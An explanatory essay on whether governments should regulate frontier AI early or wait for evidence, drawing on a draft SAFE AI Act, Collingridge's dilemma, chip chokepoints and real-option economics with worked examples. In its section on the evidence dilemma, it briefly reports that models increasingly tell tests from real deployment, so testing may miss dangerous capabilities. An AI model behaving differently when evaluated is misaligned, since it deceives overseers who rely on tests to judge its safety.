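# Acting early or waiting to learn in AI policy

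## The choice between acting now and waiting for evidence

Governments that want to regulate advanced AI can restrict its development before they know whether the restriction is necessary, or they can wait for better evidence and risk finding that the restriction no longer works or can no longer win a majority vote. Regulators have faced similar choices over fisheries, nuclear power and genetic engineering. The choice is unusually hard for AI because the evidence goes out of date within months, and some opportunities to act on it may not last much longer.

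A draft bill in the US Congress illustrates this choice. In early December 2026, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy were circulating a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act, which concerns frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. This would give CAISI the legal power to pace frontier AI, which means deliberately limiting how fast its capabilities advance, short of a permanent halt.

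If Congress passes the bill, CAISI sets a limit, and the danger that motivated it turns out to be small, companies will have delayed useful models for nothing while foreign competitors caught up. If Congress waits until the danger is clear, a foreign developer may have caught up by then, so that an American limit binds the wrong companies, or there may no longer be enough votes to pass the bill.

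Neither acting too early nor waiting too long is easy to undo. Congress can repeal a law, but *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, warns that regulatory regimes tend to be stickier than people expect, and that changing course after committing to one can be costly. Nobody can take back an AI capability that has already spread. Both options are therefore irreversible to some degree, and the argument is largely about which is more so.

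### Three unknowns that change the answer

The first unknown is the lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. A front-runner with a long enough lead can slow down alone and stay ahead. If American companies were twelve months ahead of Chinese ones and a limit delayed American models by six months, the United States would still be ahead after the delay, and its developers would have had six months for safety work. If the lead were only three months, the same limit would put China in front unless China slowed down too.

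This arithmetic treats the rival's speed as fixed, which it may not be. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a domestic slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have weaker American models to distill from (distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and worse algorithms and models to steal. If that's right, a six-month delay shrinks the US lead by less than six months. How much less depends on how heavily Chinese progress relies on distillation and theft, which the proposal, by its own account the product of less than a week's brainstorming, doesn't settle.

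Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development, but most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law on the first day of a five-year takeoff, those measures would be in force for most of it. In a one-year takeoff, they would start six months after it ended. A fast takeoff leaves no time to legislate, so the government would have to rely on roughly the powers it held when takeoff began.

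The evidence so far is consistent with more than one rate of AI progress. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find three paths to 2030 plausible in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by independent experts with advisers from more than 30 countries. Progress could slow or plateau because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Even the recent rate is fast for a legislature such as the House of Representatives, whose terms last two years. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

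The offense–defense balance describes whether an advance in AI helps attackers more than defenders, for instance in cybersecurity or biology. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A software company can use that capability to repair its product before release, and an intruder can use it to break in. If defenders usually find the flaws first, a government should want the capability to be as widely available as possible, and limiting its spread leaves everyone's software weaker. If attackers gain more, say because hospitals and utilities take months to install repairs, every additional user raises the expected damage.

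An advantage for attackers would count most against open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Developers cannot recall these models after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more in cybersecurity. The answer could also differ between fields, since a vaccine cannot reach people overnight the way a software fix can.

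How much a lead in AI matters depends on how fast AI is progressing. A three-month lead is a small gap in capability when progress is steady, but could be a very large one during a fast takeoff. So a government that measured the lead exactly but learned nothing about takeoff still wouldn't know how much the lead mattered.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The general problem is known as the dilemma of control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown, but hard to change once people know them. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his statement that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

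A technology's effects are hard to predict early on because it has no settled form, and many of them appear only when people use it at scale and adjust their habits to it. That adjustment also leads to what Collingridge called entrenchment. Firms invest in the technology, workers train to use it, and other systems come to depend on it, all of which gives people reasons to resist change. Collingridge looked for warning signs that a technology would be hard to correct, and Genus and Stirling list them: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Competition between firms or states makes the problem worse because competitors concentrate on winning along the existing path and stop looking at alternatives.

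By these criteria, AI is a mixed case. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers within hours, which makes the model easier to correct than most technologies. The data centres behind it are harder to correct because they have most of the features on Collingridge's list, and developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in them.

The dilemma is false in its strict form, which holds that early control is always uninformed and late control always too weak. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of experience and finds many technological risks that governments managed well. Some new technologies did harm in familiar ways, as with known air pollutants, so regulators understood the risk without fully understanding the technology. With nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge was poor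 but control was strong, because a modest number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. In the 1970s, biologists who feared catastrophe from early recombinant DNA experiments paused the research, assessed the risk and resumed under tighter laboratory rules.

The article attaches a condition to this good record that matters a great deal for AI. Late regulation counts as a success only where the damage builds gradually and nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. Regulation usually did come late, as with cars, where millions of dirty ones were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. The article also places AI among its hard cases because it is a "weakly defined" technology. The name covers many different activities, so a rule aimed at "AI" will miss much of the risk. Frontier AI is a narrower category. A small number of companies develop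 it on a scarce kind of hardware, which gives governments some of the control they had over nuclear power, at least while the companies remain few and the hardware scarce.

Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem in the 2026 edition of their report, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. Collingridge's emphasis is slightly different, because his concern is that waiting leads to a loss of control, rather than that harm occurs during the wait. A government can suffer either without the other.

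The report also gives reasons to doubt that time alone will produce the missing evidence. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information. The existing evidence also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition draws on work published before December 2025, when coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Later models have gone well beyond that.

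In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to picturing AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that laws on AI development would bind, but his argument doesn't depend on his authority. If it is correct, a year without a disaster is ambiguous evidence. It could mean that the technology is safer than critics feared or that developers were careful that year, and those explanations call for different policies.

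### Why advanced chips are a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can deny others access to it. The supply chain for advanced AI chips has several. The American company Nvidia designs most of the AI processors on the open market, along with the software that programmers use to run them. The main alternatives are AMD's processors and the in-house designs of companies such as Google. Nvidia has its processors made by TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates most of the world's most advanced chips. Samsung and Intel compete with TSMC, but a new factory of this kind costs tens of billions of dollars, and it can take years before enough of its chips work.

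TSMC depends in turn on extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines. A manufacturer without them can print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment, but every extra exposure adds cost and another chance of a defect. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Because these suppliers are in the United States or in countries friendly to it, a handful of governments can restrict a rival's access to computing power. They have no comparable control over algorithms, which anyone can copy.

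### What can close during the wait

The chokepoint on chip supply is one of three things a government may lose while it gathers evidence. A country without access to foreign chips has a strong incentive to build its own industry, and smugglers can profit by supplying it in the meantime. Chips it has already bought will keep working regardless of later laws.

The lead can also shrink through a rival's own research, through theft or distillation, or because the front-runner hits an obstacle. If a government waits two years to find out whether its lead is large enough to allow a slowdown, the lead may have become too small by then.

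A policy window is a limited period in which a government can adopt a measure because attention, a ready proposal and political support coincide. The term comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who used it to explain why legislatures ignore a problem for years and then act on it within weeks. In October 2026, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, a commentary on a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers, that the window for AI legislation felt "wide open". Hashim feared that a weak law would close the window by forestalling stronger regulation, which would mean that legislators can lose the window by acting as well as by waiting.

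The option value of waiting is economists' term for the expected gain from postponing a hard-to-reverse decision until more is known. This gain depends on the option still being available when the wait ends, and each of these closures removes part of that option.

### Waiting idle and waiting prepared

Advice to wait can mean doing nothing until the evidence is in. It can also mean holding off on restrictive rules while building the capacity to impose them competently, through measures such as reporting duties for developers and government testing of models. Winter and Bullock defend this second approach under the name "radical optionality".

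Winter and Bullock argue that governments should start preparing for advanced AI now because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years. They assume that there is a real possibility of AI as consequential as the industrial revolution arriving within ten years, that what it will be able to do is deeply uncertain, and that its military uses will eventually require some government oversight. On these assumptions, a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond in proportion, and may panic and regulate clumsily and harshly. Because they expect preparation to cost taxpayers money but barely slow innovation, they support almost unlimited government spending on it. They oppose a moratorium on building data centres or a treaty against frontier development, and think neither has a realistic chance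 of becoming law soon.

This strategy answers the case for doing nothing rather well. It is a weaker answer to someone who wants a binding limit now, because preparation preserves only some options. A well-staffed agency can write a better rule in 2028 than an unstaffed one could, but it can't restore a lead lost in the meantime or retrieve chips that a rival has stockpiled. The strategy also depends on somebody recognising when to move from preparation to restriction, early enough for the restriction to work. According to the evidence dilemma, governments find this hard. Winter and Bullock accept that a substantive regulatory response could become necessary if such AI were imminent and dire risks were appearing.

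The line between preparing and acting is less sharp in practice than in the essay. A statute can give CAISI the power to limit capability growth without itself setting a limit. Congress could pass the SAFE AI Act's pacing provision now, while support for it exists, and let CAISI decide whether to slow anyone down once it knows more.

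## How waiting gains value and how a closing window removes it

A law that lets CAISI limit AI development later, without setting a limit now, gives the government an option. Economists have calculated the value of such options since the 1970s by comparing a government that has to decide today with one that can wait for news before deciding.

### Learning before an irreversible step

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher asked how uncertainty about environmental damage should affect a decision to develop land. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now or leave it standing. The government knows roughly what the crops would earn, but it won't learn until next year whether the forest contains something valuable, such as a plant with medical uses. Clearing the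 forest now would make that news useless, while waiting would still let the government clear it next year.

A standard cost-benefit study would average the forest's possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and compare the result with the farm income. This undervalues preservation because it treats preservation as a final choice, although the government could later change its mind. Arrow and Fisher called this omitted value quasi-option value.

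Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formula. Let $\theta$ be the unknown fact, $B_0(\theta)$ next year's benefit if the land stays undeveloped, and $B_1(\theta)$ next year's benefit if someone develops it. Quasi-option value is then

$$E[\max\{B_0(\theta), B_1(\theta)\}] - \max\{E[B_0(\theta)], E[B_1(\theta)]\}$$

where $E$ means the probability-weighted average. A government that learns $\theta$ before choosing expects the amount before the minus sign, and a government that chooses on averages alone expects the amount after it. The difference is never negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns. It is zero if no possible news would change the choice.

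Firms face the same problem when they invest. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs 800 dollars and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for 100 dollars today. Next year the price will move permanently to either 150 or 50 dollars, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, its expected profit is 300 dollars in present value, enough to pass the usual test for an investment. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is 386 dollars, even though it gives up the first year's sales, so the flexibility to wait is worth 86 dollars. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this reasoning into a general theory in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Economists call investment opportunities that a firm can delay "real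 options", after the financial contracts that give the holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price.

Fisher proved that the environmental and financial calculations are formally equivalent. The right to postpone a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something during the delay and can still act on it. A government that waits to regulate AI therefore gains nothing if the evidence doesn't improve, or if it can no longer pass the rule once the evidence is in.

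Waiting can be the wrong choice even when quasi-option value is positive. The information gained always counts in favour of waiting, but the immediate gains from acting can outweigh it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, made this point in reply to the economist Myrick Freeman, who had confused the value of the information with the overall advantage of preserving the land. In Pindyck's example, a firm should build the factory at once if it costs less than 642 dollars, because the lost year of sales then matters more than the risk of a price fall. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that a project should go ahead only when deferring it costs more than the information from waiting is worth.

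Arrow and Fisher also assumed that evidence arrives as time passes, whether or not anyone develops the land. Sometimes people can learn only by doing. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. The need to learn by doing strengthens the case for some development. It also complicates applying Arrow and Fisher's argument to AI, because some evidence about advanced models comes only from building and using them.

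### Inaction can be irreversible too

Passing a statute and letting a dangerous AI capability spread are both hard to undo, so people who want to wait and people who want to act early can both cite Arrow and Fisher. Their theorem favours the choice that keeps more options open, but it doesn't show which choice that is.

Economists studying climate policy worked on this problem in the 1990s. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) separates sunk costs from sunk benefits. If a government orders power stations to install scrubbers, which remove pollutants from their exhaust, the money spent on them can't be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless. A cost-benefit study that ignores this sunk cost is biased towards adopting the policy. But carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so cutting emissions today avoids damage that a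 later government could not quickly undo. Ignoring this sunk benefit biases the study against the policy.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, modelled both effects together. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, to avoid permanent damage, but also to invest less in pollution-control equipment, in case the equipment proves unnecessary. According to Pindyck, an earlier model of Kolstad's showed that faster learning calls for lower emissions now if pollution control has no sunk cost. If it does, uncertainty could push emissions either way. Expecting to know more soon is therefore not enough reason by itself to delay.

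In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) argues that the news a government should worry about depends on which mistake is harder to reverse. If a pollutant is long-lived but controls are easy to relax, the government should worry more about learning that the pollutant is worse than expected, because it can loosen a strict limit later but can't remove pollution already in the air. If the pollutant disappears quickly but controls require expensive, long-lived equipment, it should worry more about learning that the pollutant is less harmful than expected, because the equipment would have been a waste. Open-weight AI models are closer to the long-lived pollutant, since a government can lift a ban on publishing them but can't reverse a release. A limit on data centres may be closer to the long-lived equipment if it drives the industry abroad for good.

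Irreversibility matters today only if it could prevent a government from doing something it might plausibly want to do later. In a study by Kolstad that Pindyck summarises, less near-term action was the better policy in a climate model covering twenty ten-year periods. Temperatures rose so slowly in the model that a government could always correct a mistake by cutting emissions a little more later, so the only irreversible loss that mattered was wasted equipment. Waiting also tends to be the better policy in other models that leave out catastrophes. Whether this result applies to AI depends on how fast AI develops. Governments could still correct a mistake during several decades of gradual progress, but perhaps not during a takeoff that lasts a year.

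### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. A government is considering a rule for frontier AI developers. There is a 0.4 probability that the danger is serious enough to justify the rule. If it is, the rule produces a net gain of 100, in whatever units the government uses to measure benefits. If it isn't, the rule costs 40. Acting now is worth

$$0.4 \times 100 - 0.6 \times 40 = 16$$

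so an ordinary cost-benefit study would recommend the rule.

Now suppose that research will eventually give a certain answer. A government that waits will pass the rule only if it is necessary, so waiting is worth $0.4 \times 100 = 40$ if the government can be sure of passing the rule later. That is 24 more than the 16 from acting now. If the government can't be sure, the value of waiting is 40 times the chance that the policy window is still open. Waiting is then better than acting now only if that chance exceeds $16/40$, or 0.40.

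If the chance is only 0.3, waiting is worth 12, and the government should act now. The information still adds 7.2 to the value of waiting, because a government that waited and learned nothing could expect only $0.3 \times 16 = 4.8$. This illustrates Fisher and Hanemann's point that quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is the wrong choice.

Evidence about AI is unlikely to be certain. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real, and the government follows it. The government then passes a necessary rule with probability $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ and an unnecessary one with probability $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. Waiting is worth $32 - 4.8 = 27.2$ if the window stays open, so the window must have at least a 0.59 chance of staying open for waiting to be better than acting now.

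The possibility of repeal changes the answer more. Suppose the evidence is certain again, but the government can repeal a mistaken early rule at a total loss of 10, including the harm the rule does before repeal. Acting now is then worth $40 - 0.6 \times 10 = 34$, and the threshold rises to 0.85. Early action also keeps an option open, because the government can pass the rule, learn whether it was a mistake, and withdraw it if so. If repeal succeeds only half the time, the average loss from a mistaken rule is 25, acting now is worth 25, and the threshold is 0.63.

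Each threshold gives a longest worthwhile wait, which is the time it takes for the chance that the window is still open to fall to that threshold. If the window closes at a steady rate of 3% a month, the chance that it is still open after $t$ months is $e^{-0.03t}$, or 70% after a year and 49% after two.

| Assumptions | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if the window stays open | Minimum chance that it stays open | Longest worthwhile wait |
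|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain answer, no repeal | 16 | 40 | 0.40 | about 30 months |
| Evidence right 80% of the time, no repeal | 16 | 27.2 | 0.59 | about 18 months |
| Certain answer, repeal at a total cost of 10 | 34 | 40 | 0.85 | about 5 months |
| Certain answer, repeal succeeds half the time | 25 | 40 | 0.63 | about 16 months |

These are upper limits, and a government does better if the answer comes sooner. Under every set of assumptions in the table, it should wait for an answer due in three months but not for one due in three years. For answers due in between, the choice depends on how good the evidence will be and how easily the government can repeal a mistake.

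The repeal figures also assume that the government learns as much with the rule in force as without it. That might be true of a reporting requirement, but a ban on training larger models could prevent the experiments that would have shown it was unnecessary. The government would then have no grounds for repeal.

### The general formula

Let $p$ be the probability that the rule is necessary, $G$ its gain if it is, and $L$ its cost if it isn't. Let $r$ be the chance that the government manages to repeal a mistaken early rule, and $c$ the total cost of the mistake when it does. Acting now is worth

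$$A = pG - (1-p)[rc + (1-r)L]$$

If the evidence is right with probability $a$, waiting is worth the following amount, provided that the window stays open:

$$W = apG - (1-a)(1-p)L$$

The formula for $W$ leaves out the repeal of a mistaken late rule, which would make waiting with imperfect evidence somewhat more attractive. If the window closes at rate $h$ a month, the government should wait only while $e^{-ht}W$ exceeds $A$, which gives a longest worthwhile wait of

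$$t^* = \frac{\ln(W/A)}{h}$$

This holds when $W$ is greater than $A$ and $A$ is greater than zero. If $A$ is negative, the government shouldn't pass the rule today, however fast the window is closing. If $W$ is no greater than $A$, the evidence isn't good enough to justify any wait. Because $h$ is in the denominator, a window that closes twice as fast halves the longest wait.

A measure can also lose strength while the government waits, even if lawmakers remain willing to pass it. An export control does less once the target country has stockpiled chips, for example. If the gain from the rule shrinks at rate $d$ a month and the eventual answer is certain, the longest wait becomes

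$$t^* = \frac{\ln(W/A)}{h+d}$$

With $d$ at 2%, the limit falls from 30 months to about 18. It falls from 5 months to about 3 when repeal costs 10, from 16 to about 9 when repeal succeeds half the time, and from 18 to about 10 when the evidence is 80% accurate. The simple formula is slightly off in the last case because a mistaken rule still costs 40 even after the benefits of a correct one have shrunk.

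A constant closing rate is a simplification. An election, for example, can close a window on a date known in advance. Pindyck compares a fixed deadline to an expiring mineral lease, and notes that irreversibility affects the decision less when there is less time to delay. A crisis has no fixed date, and Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, model lawmakers who can prepare for one whose probability rises over time. Lawmakers who act too early may bear the burden of a rule against a crisis that never comes, but if they wait too long, the crisis may come before the rule is in place.

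Fagan and Khan describe a drawback of waiting that the formula above leaves out. In their model, citizens take fewer precautions the later a rule is due to start. Lawmakers who take this into account should act earlier than they otherwise would. Something similar could happen with AI, since a developer that expects no testing requirement for five years has less reason to build secure testing facilities now.

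### The case for not passing AI bills

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), explicitly uses real options to argue that legislators should often wait before regulating a new market. Rinehart's reason is that they don't yet know where the problems will be and could commit themselves to the wrong rules. The paper disagrees with the common view that legislators should hurry because technology moves faster than law. It treats regulators as holding an option to act later, so a new rule is worthwhile only if its benefits exceed the value of that option.

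Rinehart notes that existing law already applies to AI while regulators wait, counting more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, and pointing to consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination cases. Rinehart also concedes that keeping a regulator's option open burdens companies with uncertainty, and that they often lobby for clear federal rules. The post mainly criticizes hurried state legislation. Rinehart thinks that the federal government should handle speculative risks, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

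The argument is right about the direction of the effect. If a mistaken law is hard to undo and the government can certainly act later, waiting is the better choice for every set of numbers in the table above. But Rinehart never discusses how the option might expire. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when companies should adopt AI, cites earlier work on what makes something a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limited downside in the meantime, and a meaningful decision still to make then. An agency with a broad statute meets the first requirement better than a legislature that would have to assemble a new majority.

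State legislatures could even lose the right to act altogether. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* recounts two attempts in Congress to restrict state AI laws. The Senate removed a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to use the annual defence bill also failed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes as the latest attempt to override state laws with a national framework. These attempts show that a state that waits can't be certain it will be able to act later. They don't show that the states' option is about to expire, and the 99–1 vote suggests that it was fairly safe at the time.

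The argument also depends on mistaken laws being hard to repeal. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, supports Rinehart on this point, claiming that laws without an expiry date tend to stay on the books. How often that happens is an empirical question. But if laws persist because a divided legislature rarely passes anything, waiting is also risky, because the same legislature may be unable to pass a necessary rule later.

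Advocates of waiting can reply that passing a law later may be easier than repealing one, because the companies and officials who benefit from a law may defend it, while a disaster can very quickly produce a majority for new rules. But rules passed after a disaster come too late to prevent it, and may be as clumsy as Winter and Bullock fear.

Rinehart's point about existing law may be stronger than the analogy with finance. Suppose current law already deals with half the danger in the worked example, so that the new rule would gain only 50. Acting now would be worth $0.4 \times 50 - 0.6 \times 40 = -4$, and the government should not pass the rule today even if the window is closing. Much of the dispute should therefore be about what existing law covers. Consumer protection and discrimination law apply naturally to a biased hiring tool. It is less clear that they would stop a company from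 training a dangerous model before anyone had suffered harm.

Detection also needs some early action. AEI's *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, a longer version of the argument, recommends that governments "wait and maintain regulatory options". A government that lacks the legal power or the staff to inspect frontier models may have to acquire them first. This approach is close to Winter and Bullock's strategy.

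### Where the calculation breaks down

The worked example depends heavily on the 0.4 probability that the rule is necessary. With a certain answer and no repeal, a probability of 0.3 allows a wait of about 90 months, while a probability of 0.5 allows only 17. Well-informed people could assign either probability to a danger from AI. They can't use the formula to settle which is right, but they can use it to see that their disagreement about timing comes from a disagreement about risk.

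*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting may help here because it can reveal the probabilities themselves. The chapter also describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which quasi-option value affected the decision much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Similarly, a government considering an AI rule could make a bigger mistake by misjudging the rule's benefits than by leaving out the value of waiting.

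Uncertainty about a trend can favour acting early as well as waiting. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023) model a government that doesn't know whether the cost of pollution is rising or falling over the long run, but learns by observing it. When the cost fluctuates more at random, the government waits longer on average. When the possible trends are steeper in both directions, it acts earlier on average. For AI, noisy incident reports would be a reason to wait, while a real possibility that the danger is growing very fast could be a reason to act sooner.

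When the stakes are catastrophic, how long the government should wait depends heavily on the estimated probability that the rule is necessary. Suppose the rule would prevent a loss of 10,000 and still costs 40 if it turns out to be unnecessary. The government should wait no more than about three months if the probability is 4%, but it can wait about 15 years if the probability is 0.4%. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to tell these cases apart with confidence.

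Large stakes also do not justify early action unless the action reduces the danger. Pindyck describes a model by Harry Clarke and William Reed in which pollution might lead to a catastrophe that permanently destroys all welfare. If the risk rises steeply with pollution, society should pollute less now. If the risk is the same whatever society does, society should pollute more, because restraint would not make it safer. The corresponding question for AI is whether a national limit would lower the risk or mainly move development to another country.

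A catastrophe may also be under way before anyone notices. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies experiments that can trigger a disaster after a random delay, so a quiet period doesn't prove that earlier experiments were safe. In the paper's model, the best policy can be to stop experimenting and resume later. AI could fit this pattern if, for instance, attackers had already copied a dangerous model but hadn't yet used it. A government that waited for visible harm before acting would then be too late to correct the mistake that led to it.

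Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't suit AI rules when costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm could be nearly existential. They recommend erring on the side of caution, but want governments to treat regulation as a real option that they can delay, expand, revise or abandon. The advice is sensible but leaves open how much caution a small and unknown probability of disaster justifies.

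Finally, the evidence may never arrive, or it may be too unreliable to justify waiting. In 1998, Pindyck saw little sign that the uncertainty about the social costs of global warming, acid rain or species extinction would be resolved with time, even though assessments of them kept changing. In the worked example without repeal, evidence that is right less than 62.5% of the time does not justify any wait, because the government would do at least as well by passing the rule today.

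If there is a 50% chance that a conclusive answer comes on the expected date, and otherwise nothing does, waiting is worth 28, the average of 40 and 16. At a closing rate of 3% a month, the government should then wait at most 19 months. If it has learned nothing by then, it will have to decide on the same odds it started with, and there is a 43% chance that it can no longer pass the rule.

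## Models of regulators who learn as a technology spreads

In the worked example above, the government decides only whether to pass a rule now or later. Governments can also influence how quickly AI is adopted or developed. For example, they could let banks use an AI system years before schools, or let developers train somewhat larger models each year. Since 2023, economists have built several models of this choice. These lead to conflicting recommendations, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about where evidence comes from.

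Arrow and Fisher assumed learning by waiting, in which evidence arrives as time passes. In learning by doing, evidence comes only from building or deploying more of the technology, as with exploratory oil wells, so a regulator who restricts the technology also gets less evidence.

### Slow adoption when evidence comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns only by waiting. Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful. If it is, a disaster will reveal this at a random date, so the longer society goes without one, the more confident it becomes that the technology is safe. Sectors using the technology when the disaster happens suffer damage, and some can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models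 even after finding that students learn less with them.

A sector should switch once the extra output today is worth more than the expected loss from being caught in a disaster:

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta_i-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

Here $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates $g_O$ and $g_N$, and $\alpha$ measures how well the new one suits the sector. The new technology is harmful with probability $\mu$. If it is, disaster strikes at rate $\lambda$ a year, and there is then a probability $\eta$ that the sector is stuck. The damage in sector $i$ is $\delta_i Q_N$ a year, so a more capable technology does more harm. Society discounts the future at rate $\rho$.

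Adoption should be gradual because the probability of harm, $\mu$, falls with each year that passes without a disaster, while the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. The technology becomes worth using in one sector after another, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption should usually speed up over time, making the adoption curve convex, because the damage society can tolerate is roughly proportional to $1/\mu$, which rises slowly while $\mu$ is high and quickly once it is close to zero. This acceleration depends on sectors differing in how dangerous the technology would be there. If they differ in how useful it is instead, learning tends to make adoption fast at first and slower later.

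In the model, slower adoption can be better when a technology improves faster. If a sector is stuck with a harmful technology, the yearly harm grows as the technology becomes more capable. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years gives up relatively little of them.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the new technology has a 20% initial probability of being harmful. If it is harmful, the expected time until disaster is 20 years, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. There is a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. But their equations imply that the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years instead of 18, because it overtakes the old one earlier. After about 22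 years, more sectors should be using the new technology if it is the slower-growing one. By year 40, about three-quarters of sectors should be using it, compared with only about 30% for the faster-growing one.

These dates aren't forecasts for AI. The initial 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The model also requires the technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, so it can't represent the much faster growth that some people expect from a takeoff. The growth result holds only if damages are large enough to outweigh the technology's benefits (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024, abstract of the published version). With smaller damages, faster growth can justify faster adoption.

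Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in each one. A uniform tax can delay adoption but can't change the order. Temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors can change the order, and Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some such ban is always better than no regulation when companies ignore part of the harm.

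In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the case for delay depends on the assumption that evidence of harm arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They make this assumption mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early adoption could help people learn.

### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. A planner chooses how much of the economy adopts AI in the first period and reconsiders in the second. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. The planner therefore learns nothing under a complete ban and is certain to discover any harm under full adoption.

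Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. A planner who could never learn whether AI is harmful should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Now suppose the probability is 35%, but the planner learns by adopting AI and can withdraw it if it proves harmful. Full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period. In the second, the planner continues only if AI has proved safe, which yields 0.65 on average, or 0.585 if the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. The expected total is 0.185, so the planner should adopt AI everywhere in the first period, since there is no other way to find out whether it is harmful.

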